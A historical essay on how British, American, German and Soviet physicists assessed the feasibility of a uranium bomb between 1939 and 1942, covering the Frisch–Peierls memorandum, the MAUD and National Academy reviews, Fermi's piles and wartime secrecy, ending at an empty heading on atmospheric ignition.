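Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, waited until 11 October to deliver Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Roosevelt appointed the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Five days before the committee first met, Szilard asked the Union Carbide and Carbon Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. An executive replied that he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money.

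Szilard recalled that at the committee's meeting on 21 October, the Army's representative said it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale wins wars anyway. Wigner replied politely that if so, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget, and the officer told them they could have their money.

The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and named both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities. According to the Smyth Report, the Army and Navy transferred $6,000 in February 1940. Badash and colleagues call this a considerable sum when many officials and scientists doubted that the government should pay for university research. But the money was meant for materials to measure how carbon absorbs neutrons, and it took four months to arrive.

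According to Szilard, nobody in America ran any experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium from July 1939 until the following spring. Fermi had turned to cosmic rays. Szilard was impatient, but the official dates support his account. During those months, John Dunning's group at Columbia was doing other fission research, on uranium-235.

Early in 1940 Szilard read a paper by Joliot on uranium and water, and concluded that the mixture came so close to sustaining a chain reaction that uranium and graphite should sustain one. When he asked Fermi what he thought of the paper, Fermi said, "Not much." In February Szilard submitted an article on graphite to the *Physical Review*. He told the government, through Einstein, that he would publish it unless officials took an interest.

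### What physicists agreed on by the end of 1939

By then anyone who followed the subject knew that a fission bomb was conceivable. The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery of fission meant someone could build a bomb that would destroy a city. But most physicists who discussed such a weapon still said "if". Badash and colleagues write that those drawn into the work "did not believe a weapon could be constructed", but felt they had to prove it for themselves in case Hitler got one. Frisch discounted the chain reaction in his review of the year's physics for the Chemical Society of London.

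*1939* (2013), a survey from the time that a blog reposted without an author's name, was more sceptical still. It described as debatable whether even a block of pure uranium, or of a single isotope, could explode, and gave the consensus as "that it would not". An anonymous survey is weak evidence of a consensus, particularly as Bohr had argued the opposite about uranium-235 in April. But someone summing up the year could hardly have written this if physicists had already agreed that a bomb was possible. They thought the idea deserved attention but were still divided on nearly everything that would make it practical.

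### Carbon and uranium-235

In the spring of 1940, Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota separated a tiny quantity of uranium-235, and tests with Dunning's group confirmed that slow neutrons split this isotope, as Bohr had said. These results narrowed the disagreement. They strengthened Bohr's objection, but they also identified the material a uranium bomb would need.

Meanwhile, Fermi, Szilard and Anderson used some of the new graphite to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. When the Uranium Committee met on 28 April, its members knew about uranium-235 but were still waiting for the carbon figure, and they made no definite recommendations. By mid-May, Sachs could report that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had thought. Graphite therefore had a considerable chance of working as a moderator, as Szilard had expected.

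The group had also improved its figures for capture in uranium-238 and for the slowing of neutrons in carbon. Pegram judged that August that the chain reaction was neither proved nor disproved, but he added, in a passage quoted in the Smyth Report, that the signs were "more favorable than any conclusions that could fairly have been claimed" before. On 15 June an advisory group recommended spending about $40,000 on better measurements of the constants and about $100,000 on uranium and graphite for a trial at one-fifth to one-quarter of the size thought necessary for a chain reaction.

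## March 1940 to December 1942: the reviews that settled the question and the first reactor

In 1939 physicists mostly argued about natural uranium. Those who considered pure uranium-235 usually got no further than the difficulty of collecting it, and hardly anyone had calculated how much a bomb would need. Around February 1940, as Reed recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls that question. The two refugee physicists, both at the University of Birmingham, estimated about 600 grams.

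Peierls had previously thought the critical mass would be measured in tons. His 1939 formula already dealt with fast neutrons, and the estimate fell to about a pound because he and Frisch now applied it to pure uranium-235 instead of natural uranium. With no uranium-238 to capture neutrons, a far smaller piece can sustain a reaction, and fast neutrons carry it on quickly enough for an explosion. Niels Bohr had objected in 1939 that separating enough uranium-235 would take a whole country's efforts, but this was much less discouraging if so little was needed. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, wrote that earlier arguments had seemed to exclude a bomb but had apparently overlooked the possibility of using pure uranium-235. Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers, and that he and Frisch were unusual only in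 asking the questions.

Frisch and Peierls also wrote a short summary for officials, in which they compared the explosion to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite and expected the blast to cover the centre of a big city. They thought that separating the uranium might take only several months in the most favourable circumstances, and that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive". The bombs of 1945 bore out their prediction about cities, but separation took far longer and cost far more than they had hoped.

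### A wrong number and a right conclusion

Their estimate of the critical mass was too low by a factor of about 77. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed. They had overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which they had to assume because nobody yet had a pure sample of the isotope to measure.

Later writers disagree about how defensible the assumption was. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) calls the result a "gross underestimate" but says the assumption was not unreasonable at the time. Reed, in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), considers the analysis "fundamentally sound". *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is the most critical, blaming two physically wrong assumptions, one of which was a value for fission twenty times larger than the one known in 1940. If that is right, the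 error was less excusable than Frisch and Peierls's defenders suggest.

Frisch and Peierls wrote that the only uncertainty was the critical size, that their estimate of it relied on theoretical ideas nobody had positively confirmed, and that measurements on a small amount of separated uranium would settle the matter. The estimate was wrong, and the measurements they proposed would correct it, but they were too confident in calling the critical size the only uncertainty.

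Frisch and Peierls's conclusion that a bomb could work survived their error because it required only a critical mass that a factory could produce and an aeroplane could carry. The correct figure, 46 kilograms, met that condition, though several tons would not have. But a factory would have to separate 77 times as much uranium-235 for each critical mass as they had estimated, so they badly underestimated the time and money a bomb would take. It is hard to know whether British officials would have acted as quickly on the correct figure.

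### From scepticism to a verdict in Britain

Mark Oliphant, who ran the Birmingham physics department, forwarded the memorandum to Henry Tizard, the government adviser who had thought nobody could make a bomb. Tizard asked G. P. Thomson to convene a committee. Thomson had tried to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium and had decided by February 1940 that it was not worth pursuing, but the memorandum made him reconsider.

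Thomson's committee first met on 10 April 1940. Its members included James Chadwick and John Cockcroft. It took the name MAUD from a puzzling line in a telegram from Bohr, which turned out to refer to Bohr's housekeeper. Officials kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee because they were foreigners, so Thomson used them as consultants.

Groups at four universities divided up the work. Chadwick's group at Liverpool tried to measure how readily uranium-235 splits, but it had only natural uranium and got inconclusive results. By March 1941, Alfred Nier had separated a microscopic sample of uranium-235 in the United States, and a team at the Carnegie Institution of Washington was working through a list of measurements Chadwick had sent. Uranium-235 split less readily than Frisch and Peierls had assumed, which raised the estimated critical mass more than tenfold, to about eight kilograms. That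 was still small enough for a bomb, though a result of a few tons could have ended the project.

In its July 1941 report, the MAUD Committee (1941) recalled that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had become increasingly convinced as it worked. Thomson's own judgment in February 1940 supports this account, although people asking for money often describe themselves as converted sceptics. The committee now considered a uranium bomb "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It expected a bomb with about 25 pounds of active material to do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT, and thought the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943.

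The members admitted "one outstanding difficulty", which was that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a piece of uranium-235 below the critical mass does not explode at all. A demonstration would have required building most of the industry needed for the weapon, so the government had to decide without one.

The committee therefore asked how wrong its numbers would have to be to change the answer. It acknowledged that the critical size was still uncertain, but thought it "most unlikely" that its best estimate was far enough off to invalidate the general conclusions. The estimate was several times too low, but the conclusions held. The report persuaded the British government to start a weapons programme, code-named Tube Alloys.

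### Oliphant goes to America

British scientists had been sending their minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, chairman of the American Uranium Committee, and were puzzled to hear almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. By his account, he found that Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to the committee.

Oliphant went to a committee meeting himself. Samuel Allison, a new member, recalled that Oliphant "said 'bomb' in no uncertain terms" and told the Americans they had no right to work on power plants. Oliphant said the bomb would cost $25 million and Britain had neither the money nor the manpower. He then visited Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who pressed the case with Arthur Compton, a physicist at Chicago, and James Conant, who worked closely with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research.

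Leo Szilard later wrote that if Congress knew the true history of the project, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. Smyth mentions the visit only as one of many informal discussions that summer. Bush and Conant had already seen accounts of British opinion, including a draft of the report, so Oliphant cannot have been their only source. He probably had more influence on Lawrence, who was on a committee that would soon have to make its own judgment about the bomb.

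### Three reviews in six months

That committee, part of the National Academy of Sciences (1941), reported on uranium three times that year, on 17 May, 11 July and 6 November, each time to answer a different question.

Briggs had asked for an impartial review in the spring, and a National Academy of Sciences committee carried it out. Compton chaired the committee, and the other active members were Lawrence, William Coolidge, John Slater and John Van Vleck. In May they were mainly trying to decide whether the research deserved "larger funds and facilities and more pressure". They recommended six months of much more intensive work, which might show either that the country needed a large programme or that physicists had more urgent things to do.

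The members were thinking mostly about a slow-neutron chain reaction in ordinary uranium. They listed three military uses: radioactive material that aircraft could scatter, power for ships and submarines, and bombs, which they hardly expected before 1945. They thought continued work had a better than even chance of producing the reaction, and that with enough support it might take 18 months. The first reactor started about two weeks after those 18 months ended. The forecast was impressive, though its closeness was partly luck.

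Bush then asked for a report on the engineering. The Academy added Oliver Buckley of Bell Telephone Laboratories and L. W. Chubb of Westinghouse to the committee, and Coolidge submitted the July report while Compton was in South America. The main news came from Berkeley, where physicists had made tiny amounts of element 94, later called plutonium, and found that slow neutrons split it. In a memorandum that Smyth quotes, Lawrence pointed out that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium might produce this element in large amounts. A reactor might therefore be a route to a bomb. Even so, the committee remained vague about military uses.

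Smyth writes that by September Compton and Lawrence wanted a third report because of new measurements on uranium-235 and growing confidence that engineers could separate it. Bush and Conant also knew how optimistic the British had become. Three more members joined: the chemical engineer W. K. Lewis, Robert Mulliken and George Kistiakowsky. Kistiakowsky had argued in an earlier paper that a nuclear explosion would do little damage because most of its energy would go into heating the air.

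This time the committee had to say whether a uranium-235 bomb would work, how destructive it would be, how long it would take to build and what it would cost. All ten members approved the answer.

### Why 2 to 100 kilograms was close enough

The National Academy of Sciences committee wrote that bringing together enough uranium-235 would produce a bomb of "superlatively destructive power". It called this statement "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". On the next page it put the necessary mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms.

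The committee was sure a bomb could be made, even though its estimate of the bomb's size was uncertain by a factor of fifty. It attributed this range mainly to poor measurements of how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, which would be difficult to improve until someone had separated a considerable quantity of the isotope. It did not think the exact size mattered much within those limits, because a larger bomb would also be more destructive.

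The verdict depended on whether the critical mass was small enough to be practical, and every value in the estimated range was. A hundred kilograms of uranium metal takes up little more than five litres, and an aircraft could carry it. A narrower range can be much less informative if it includes the threshold. A graphite pile can sustain a chain reaction only if its multiplication factor k is at least 1, so someone who knew only that k would be between 0.9 and 1.1 would have a far more precise estimate but could not tell whether the pile would work.

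The committee also estimated that destroying Germany's military and industrial targets would take a total of 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235. A smaller critical mass would mean more and smaller bombs, but the separation plants would still have to produce a similar total.

The range mattered more for the date of the first weapon. A plant producing a kilogram a day, the output the British were considering, would make enough for a 2-kilogram bomb in two days but need more than three months for a 100-kilogram one. So the committee claimed much less certainty about the schedule than about the explosion.

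The range was wide enough to include the modern figure of 46 kilograms, which is near its middle. The single figures that Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD Committee had given were too low.

### Forecasts and results

| Forecast | Amount of uranium-235 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | About 0.6 kg (critical mass) | Several months for separation, at best | "Certainly not prohibitive" |
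| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | About 11 kg (in one bomb) | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | About £5 million for a separation plant |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg (critical mass) | Three or four years | $50–100 million for a separation plant, about $30 million for the rest |
| Result | About 46 kg (modern critical mass) | First bomb test in July 1945 | About $2 billion for the whole project |

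The Academy's committee predicted the timing well. It said bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years "if all possible effort" went into the programme, and the first test came three years and eight months later. By then the United States had material for only a few bombs, so it is debatable whether the quantity was significant. The date the British predicted was at least a year and a half too early.

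The cost estimate was much worse. The committee's figures add up to between $80 million and $130 million, and the project cost fifteen to twenty-five times as much. The comparison is not quite fair, because the committee had assumed a single plant, while the government paid for several separation methods and for plutonium production. This spending also helps explain why the schedule held, since the project could pursue several methods at once instead of waiting to learn which would succeed.

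The committee had called its costs "only the roughest estimates" because engineers did not yet have the data to improve them. It was most confident about the physics, which it got right, and least confident about the costs, which it got badly wrong. Several of its numbers were poor, but readers could have used its stated confidence to judge which conclusions to rely on.

It also underestimated the damage. It estimated that each kilogram of uranium-235 would do as much damage as about 30 tons of TNT, which gives at most 3,000 tons for a 100-kilogram bomb. The Hiroshima bomb released energy equivalent to about 15,000 tons.

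### Were the two reviews independent?

A British and an American committee had now both concluded that a bomb would work. *The Manhattan Project*, a later history, describes the Americans as confirming the MAUD Committee's basic conclusions, though with less optimism than the British. Smyth went further and called the two sets of reports "independent evaluations", on the grounds that the Academy's committee had not received the British review.

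That may be true of the review itself, but the committee's own reports show that it knew a good deal about British work. In May the National Academy of Sciences committee cited the views of British experts, described an encouraging experiment by Hans von Halban in England, and recommended flying Halban over at once. It supported its advice with the "seemingly unanimous judgment" of those in both countries who had studied the subject closely.

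In its November report, the National Academy of Sciences committee also mentioned hearing from England that the physicist G. I. Taylor put the bomb's destructiveness at about ten times the committee's own estimate. The committee added that it had not seen Taylor's calculation and could not judge it. In an appendix, it compared its results with those in a secret British manuscript by Maurice Pryce, who worked with Chadwick.

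Lawrence also linked the two groups. A British liaison officer had passed him a letter in which Cockcroft suggested looking into plutonium, and Oliphant had visited him. In September, Conant, who knew the British views, discussed the matter with Lawrence and Compton. Information also went to the British. The MAUD Committee acknowledged that the Americans had done "one or two pieces of laboratory work" for it, which included the measurements on Nier's sample.

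So Smyth's claim is too strong. The Academy's committee did make its own calculations, and it estimated less destructive power, a longer schedule and a much higher cost than the British had, which it would hardly have done if it were merely repeating their opinion. Its agreement with the British is therefore good evidence against an arithmetic error, but much weaker evidence against a mistake in measurements or assumptions that both groups shared. The committee had also taken up the question partly because it, or its sponsors, knew the British answer.

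### The decision to expand

On 9 October 1941, four weeks before the Academy's verdict arrived, Bush and Vice-President Henry Wallace discussed the subject with President Roosevelt. Bush summarised the British conclusions and, according to Smyth, pointed out how uncertain the predictions were. Roosevelt agreed to a broader programme. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, Bush was to move as fast as possible to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but he needed further permission to begin production.

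The British review persuaded Bush to ask for more, and Roosevelt to agree. The Academy's report then gave Bush a more cautious American endorsement that had engineers' names on it. He sent it to Roosevelt on 27 November. The government announced the reorganised programme to the Uranium Section just before the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

At that point physicists had not achieved a chain reaction or separated any appreciable amount of uranium-235, and most of the materials they needed existed only in small quantities. By November the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. Smyth thought the most important result of the previous eighteen months was that the bomb's critical size was "almost certainly within practical limits".

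Historians usually date Roosevelt's written reply to the Academy's report to 19 January 1942. The reply is a brief handwritten "OK" with an incomplete date, and Reed has asked whether it was written on 19 June instead. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, dated 9 March, Bush (1942) said he had expedited the work "in every way possible" since the October meeting. Roosevelt approved the construction of production plants that summer, and the Army chose a site for them in Tennessee in September, both before anyone had built a working reactor.

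### Piles that were too small

The physicists had meanwhile been working towards a chain reaction in natural uranium, which they could approach in steps. Enrico Fermi could estimate k from piles of graphite and uranium too small to sustain a reaction, whereas a bomb has no useful miniature version.

Fermi's group at Columbia University set up its first such pile around July 1941. According to Smyth, it was a graphite cube about 8 feet on a side with about 7 tons of uranium oxide distributed through it. Slightly larger versions followed in September and October, and one gave the k of about 0.87 that Fermi reported that autumn.

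The figure was low for known reasons. The graphite was very pure by commercial standards, but it contained about one part in 500,000 of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The iron containers holding the uranium oxide also absorbed neutrons. Physicists could build another pile to measure how much purer materials helped, but all the improvements together had to raise the figure by 0.13.

Early in 1942 Compton brought most of the work together at the University of Chicago, in what he called the Metallurgical Laboratory. Manufacturers gradually supplied purer graphite and uranium. That July a test pile with purified oxide gave a k of 1.007, the first value above 1, according to a later chapter of the Smyth Report.

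A k of 1.007 was only just above the threshold. Even in an infinitely large pile, the number of neutrons would take about a hundred generations to double. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so it would have had to be enormous to work with so small a surplus. The physicists needed still better materials to build one of a reasonable size. But after July they no longer had to argue about whether a graphite pile could reach the threshold. Anyone who had followed the tests and accepted Fermi's method now had good reason to expect a working reactor.

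### The reactor and the bomb

Fermi's group built the reactor, later known as Chicago Pile-1, in a court under the stands of the university's football field. They counted neutrons as they added each part and used the counts to predict when the reactor would be large enough to sustain a chain reaction. On 2 December 1942 they withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons, until the reaction sustained itself. They ran the reactor at about half a watt, then raised the power to 200 watts ten days later.

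This was the first demonstration of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. It probably surprised few of the physicists present, who had seen k rise past 1 that summer. It meant more to engineers and officials who could not judge Fermi's calculations. One spectator, Crawford Greenewalt, worked for the chemical company DuPont. The Army wanted DuPont to build plutonium plants, which would need large reactors, and the company could now see that a small one worked.

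The reactor was much weaker evidence for the uranium-235 bomb. It used slow neutrons in natural uranium, whereas the bomb would need fast neutrons in a nearly pure isotope. A failed reactor would have seriously threatened the plutonium route but left the Academy's argument about uranium-235 largely unaffected. The reactor's success did not reduce the uncertainty about uranium-235's critical mass.

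A bomb was first demonstrated on 16 July 1945 in the New Mexico desert, two and a half years after the reactor and more than three and a half years after the Academy's verdict. The test settled the matter for soldiers and politicians who had paid for the project on the word of physicists. But that bomb used plutonium. The uranium-235 bomb, the kind the MAUD Committee and the Academy had assessed, was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August without a prior test. The project had very little uranium-235 to spare, and its physicists were confident that the bomb would work.

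## 1939 to 1945: secrecy, and different conclusions in Germany and the Soviet Union

In 1941, British and American committees judged a uranium bomb feasible, starting from papers that German and Soviet physicists could also read. But German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war, and the Soviet government began a small programme only after its spies reported what Britain and America were doing.

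### The attempt to withhold results

Leo Szilard had wanted physicists to keep chain-reaction research secret since 1935, when he suggested showing results only to nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. As Weart recounts, Szilard feared that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that fission might release neutrons and so lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Enrico Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of restricting publication. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

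The Columbia physicists had also found the neutrons and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to stop publication. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission.

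On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to his friend Hans von Halban, a colleague of Joliot's. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts, but he went along.

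The French team refused, cabling that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington physicists had already announced the same discovery. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought nuclear power was much closer than bombs and needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group.

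At Columbia the decision was up to George Pegram, who also relied on a mistake. Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* that Isidor Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber there knew the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. Rabi didn't know that Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet.

Within days of the French paper on the number of neutrons, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the German education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to The New York Review of Books, German scientists were alerting the Army to a possible new explosive by the end of that month. Weart considers it disastrous that Szilard's plan for secrecy failed. But the same paper led G. P. Thomson to warn the British government, so secrecy might have delayed Britain as well as Germany.

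### Censorship by mail

After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans and Soviets continued to publish. The American government left the decision about whether to publish to physicists. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of the Uranium Committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper on graphite, and he persuaded Herbert Anderson to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was in proof. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the new carbon measurement secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but Pegram eventually took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into the element later named plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it.

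A few weeks later, two Berkeley physicists published their observation of the first step in the process Turner had described. They had not seen its connection with chain reactions, and voluntary censorship could work only if authors recognised which of their results were sensitive.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him fission papers before printing them. His group passed sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks Breit controlled what Americans published on fission, without any government order. Only physicists on his mailing list could still criticise one another's work.

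### Two secret measurements of graphite

By August 1939 the German Army Ordnance Office had a fission programme under the physicist Kurt Diebner. The office drafted Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and other scientists, who became known as the Uranium Club. They worked at several institutions and sent their reports to the office, which passed them on to those it thought needed to know.

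In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how strongly German graphite absorbed neutrons. Bothe concluded that graphite could not serve as a moderator with natural uranium. The German programme concentrated on heavy water instead, and never got enough of it. Heisenberg later blamed Bothe's measurement. Weart accepted that the Germans had got carbon wrong, and thought publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

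Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They found that Bothe and Fermi had relied on the same faulty measurement of how carbon scatters neutrons, made at Columbia in 1935. The error made absorption look about a fifth stronger than it was. Fermi's secret 1940 figure for absorption was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but almost certainly by mistake, because his graphite was not pure. A repeat in 1942 gave a figure more than 60 per cent higher.

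The two programmes ran into the same puzzle. Within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe used the same test for impurities, and both missed more than half of what they should have found. Szilard in New York and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen each suspected that the test was losing boron. In peacetime they could have compared their findings. Even within Germany, Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in the graphite. Open publication would not have guaranteed a correction, though, since the faulty 1935 figure had been published openly and both sides had trusted it.

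Bothe's evidence was also weaker than his conclusion. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the Uranium Club, had calculated how much absorption a chain reaction could tolerate. Bothe's estimate for pure carbon was about 4 per cent below that limit, with a margin of error of about 13 per cent, so it could not show whether carbon was above or below the limit.

Still, Park and colleagues argue that the error did not decide the matter. German graphite did contain too much boron. In its February 1942 review, the Army acknowledged this but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. The coke needed to make graphite was also scarce. The Americans had access to an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania, but their test pile of May 1942 still reached a k of only 0.995. This is a convincing defence of Bothe's verdict on the graphite he had, but not of his broader claim about carbon.

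### The German decision of 1942

Gottstein (2016), a physicist who worked under Heisenberg after the war, defends him in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*. Gottstein writes that by 1941 Heisenberg believed a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. In October 1941 Heisenberg told a friend that using atomic energy for large-scale destruction was imagination run wild, at least for the near future.

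That December the Soviet army pushed the Germans back near Moscow and the United States entered the war. Germany now faced a long war with too little steel, coal and oil. Army Ordnance declared that it could justify uranium research only "if it is certain that an application will be achieved in the foreseeable future". The review completed on 28 February 1942 found that the research would not be decisive soon, and the Army handed the research to the education ministry.

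An anonymous report to Army Ordnance that spring estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at between 10 and 100 kilograms, close to the American National Academy's range of 2 to 100 kilograms. But the Germans demanded certainty about the timing. If the Americans had demanded the same certainty in early 1942, before their first chain reaction, they would have had to stop as well.

### What Heisenberg understood

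From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. On 6 August the scientists heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the bomb was nuclear, because he could not imagine that the Americans had 10 tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, reminded Heisenberg that he used to say 50 kilograms would be enough. Later that evening Heisenberg told Hahn, "quite honestly I have never worked it out", and explained that he had never believed anyone could obtain the pure isotope. He then estimated that a bomb would need about a ton.

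Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, believe Heisenberg. They point out that his reasoning that night did not give the critical mass, and that he also made an arithmetic mistake, since his own method should have given 13 tons. They see no convincing evidence that he had done a proper calculation during the war or understood bomb physics in depth. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose went further in a letter to *Nature*, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, maintaining that Heisenberg had calculated a critical mass of tons and that the transcripts proved the mistake.

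Other writers think Heisenberg understood more than he showed that evening. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, attributes much of the confusion to the sparse first news reports and to the Germans' desperate wish to believe they had not been outdone. Gottstein points to the much smaller figures of 1942. That June a field marshal asked how large a bomb it would take to destroy a city like London, and Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. Gottstein thinks Heisenberg had only ever made rough estimates and had forgotten them after three years of other work.

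Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz suggested instead that Heisenberg was hiding what he knew because he hoped to bargain with it. He would have needed considerable presence of mind to do that, and Gottstein prefers the simpler explanation.

On 14 August Heisenberg gave the other internees a much better account of how a bomb works, although Walker says it still lacked an accurate critical mass. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who inferred that Heisenberg lacked critical information he could have derived if he had tried, and so had not been working on a bomb.

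On both readings, Heisenberg made no careful calculation of the critical mass during the war. The estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms, which historians often attribute to him, makes it unlikely that the Army gave up because physicists had told it a bomb needed tons. It does not show that he knew how to calculate the number, since a rough guess can fall in the right range. He may have left the calculation undone because he thought it pointless, found it harder than he expected or preferred not to know.

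The transcripts are unlikely to settle this. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British kept no recordings, transcribed only the passages they thought important and preserved most of those only in English. The scientists were also working out how to explain themselves. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had suggested a possible bomb material to the Army in 1940, said they had failed because they did not want to succeed, "on principle". Hahn did not believe it, and another internee, Erich Bagge, called it absurd.

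### Flerov and the missing papers

Soviet physicists followed the published research closely. In October 1939 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton used it to work out which moderators would suit a natural-uranium reactor, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*. Uranium was so scarce that Igor Kurchatov, who led a laboratory in Leningrad, sent young colleagues to buy its salts from photographic shops. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* argued from mostly foreign papers that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible, and urged military work on it. But Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the usual assumption was that nobody could develop a nuclear weapon in the foreseeable future. Fission research stopped after Germany invaded that June.

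In 1940 Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. While serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals to see how other physicists had responded. He found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, according to the profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* from Scientific Russia. The Nuclear Museum records that he wrote to Kurchatov and then to Stalin in 1942.

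Breit's censorship had hidden the results but revealed that they were being kept secret. A general drop in physics papers would have meant little, because many physicists had left their usual research for radar and other war work. The disappearance of a single subject was much better evidence of secrecy. But Flerov could infer from it only that Americans took uranium seriously, not whether a bomb would work.

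According to Gottstein, people in the Soviet Union later applied similar reasoning to Germany and concluded, correctly, that bomb work could not be taking up all of the German physicists' time. American physicists capable of bomb work had stopped publishing, but Heisenberg had edited a book on cosmic rays with chapters by other members of the Uranium Club.

It is hard to say how much Flerov's letter influenced Stalin, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American work since 1941. The Wilson Center attributes the small weapons programme that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943 to both scientists and intelligence. Kurchatov, who led it, complained that it had too little support. By March 1943 he was reading reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who spied for the Soviet Union. Because the Soviet decision relied partly on British and American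 conclusions, it is weak independent evidence that a bomb was feasible.

### Time, cost and fear

Frisch and Peierls's 1940 calculation gave Britain an early reason to investigate uranium-235. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he had not worked out how much of the isotope a bomb needed because he thought nobody could separate enough of it, which is nearly circular. By the spring of 1942, however, the German Army had a usable estimate, so the lack of one cannot fully explain its decision.

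Time and cost explain more of Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000 workers, and Diebner complained that officials wanted only immediate results. German caution about the schedule was reasonable, since even the United States, with far greater resources, did not test its first bomb until two months after Germany surrendered. But Heisenberg wrongly thought that Germany's enemies probably couldn't build one during the war either.

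The Americans and British also feared a German bomb, while Heisenberg and his colleagues believed that they were ahead and had less reason to hurry. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project. Those reports were true, but they suggested a danger that did not exist. The Manhattan Project continued even though, as Bohr later recalled, intelligence had made it clear by the autumn of 1943 that Germany could not build a bomb before the war ended.

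## 1942 to 2004: three nuclear predictions with different outcomes

The physicists who judged the uranium bomb feasible in 1941 were right, but one success is poor evidence of how far people can trust theory before a test. Nuclear physicists made three other predictions under similar conditions. They correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They expected to build a hydrogen bomb and succeeded, but only after changing the design. Much later, a small group reported a way to release the energy stored in an unusual form of hafnium, and the US government kept funding the work after other physicists had looked for the effect and not found it.

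### The fear of a burning atmosphere

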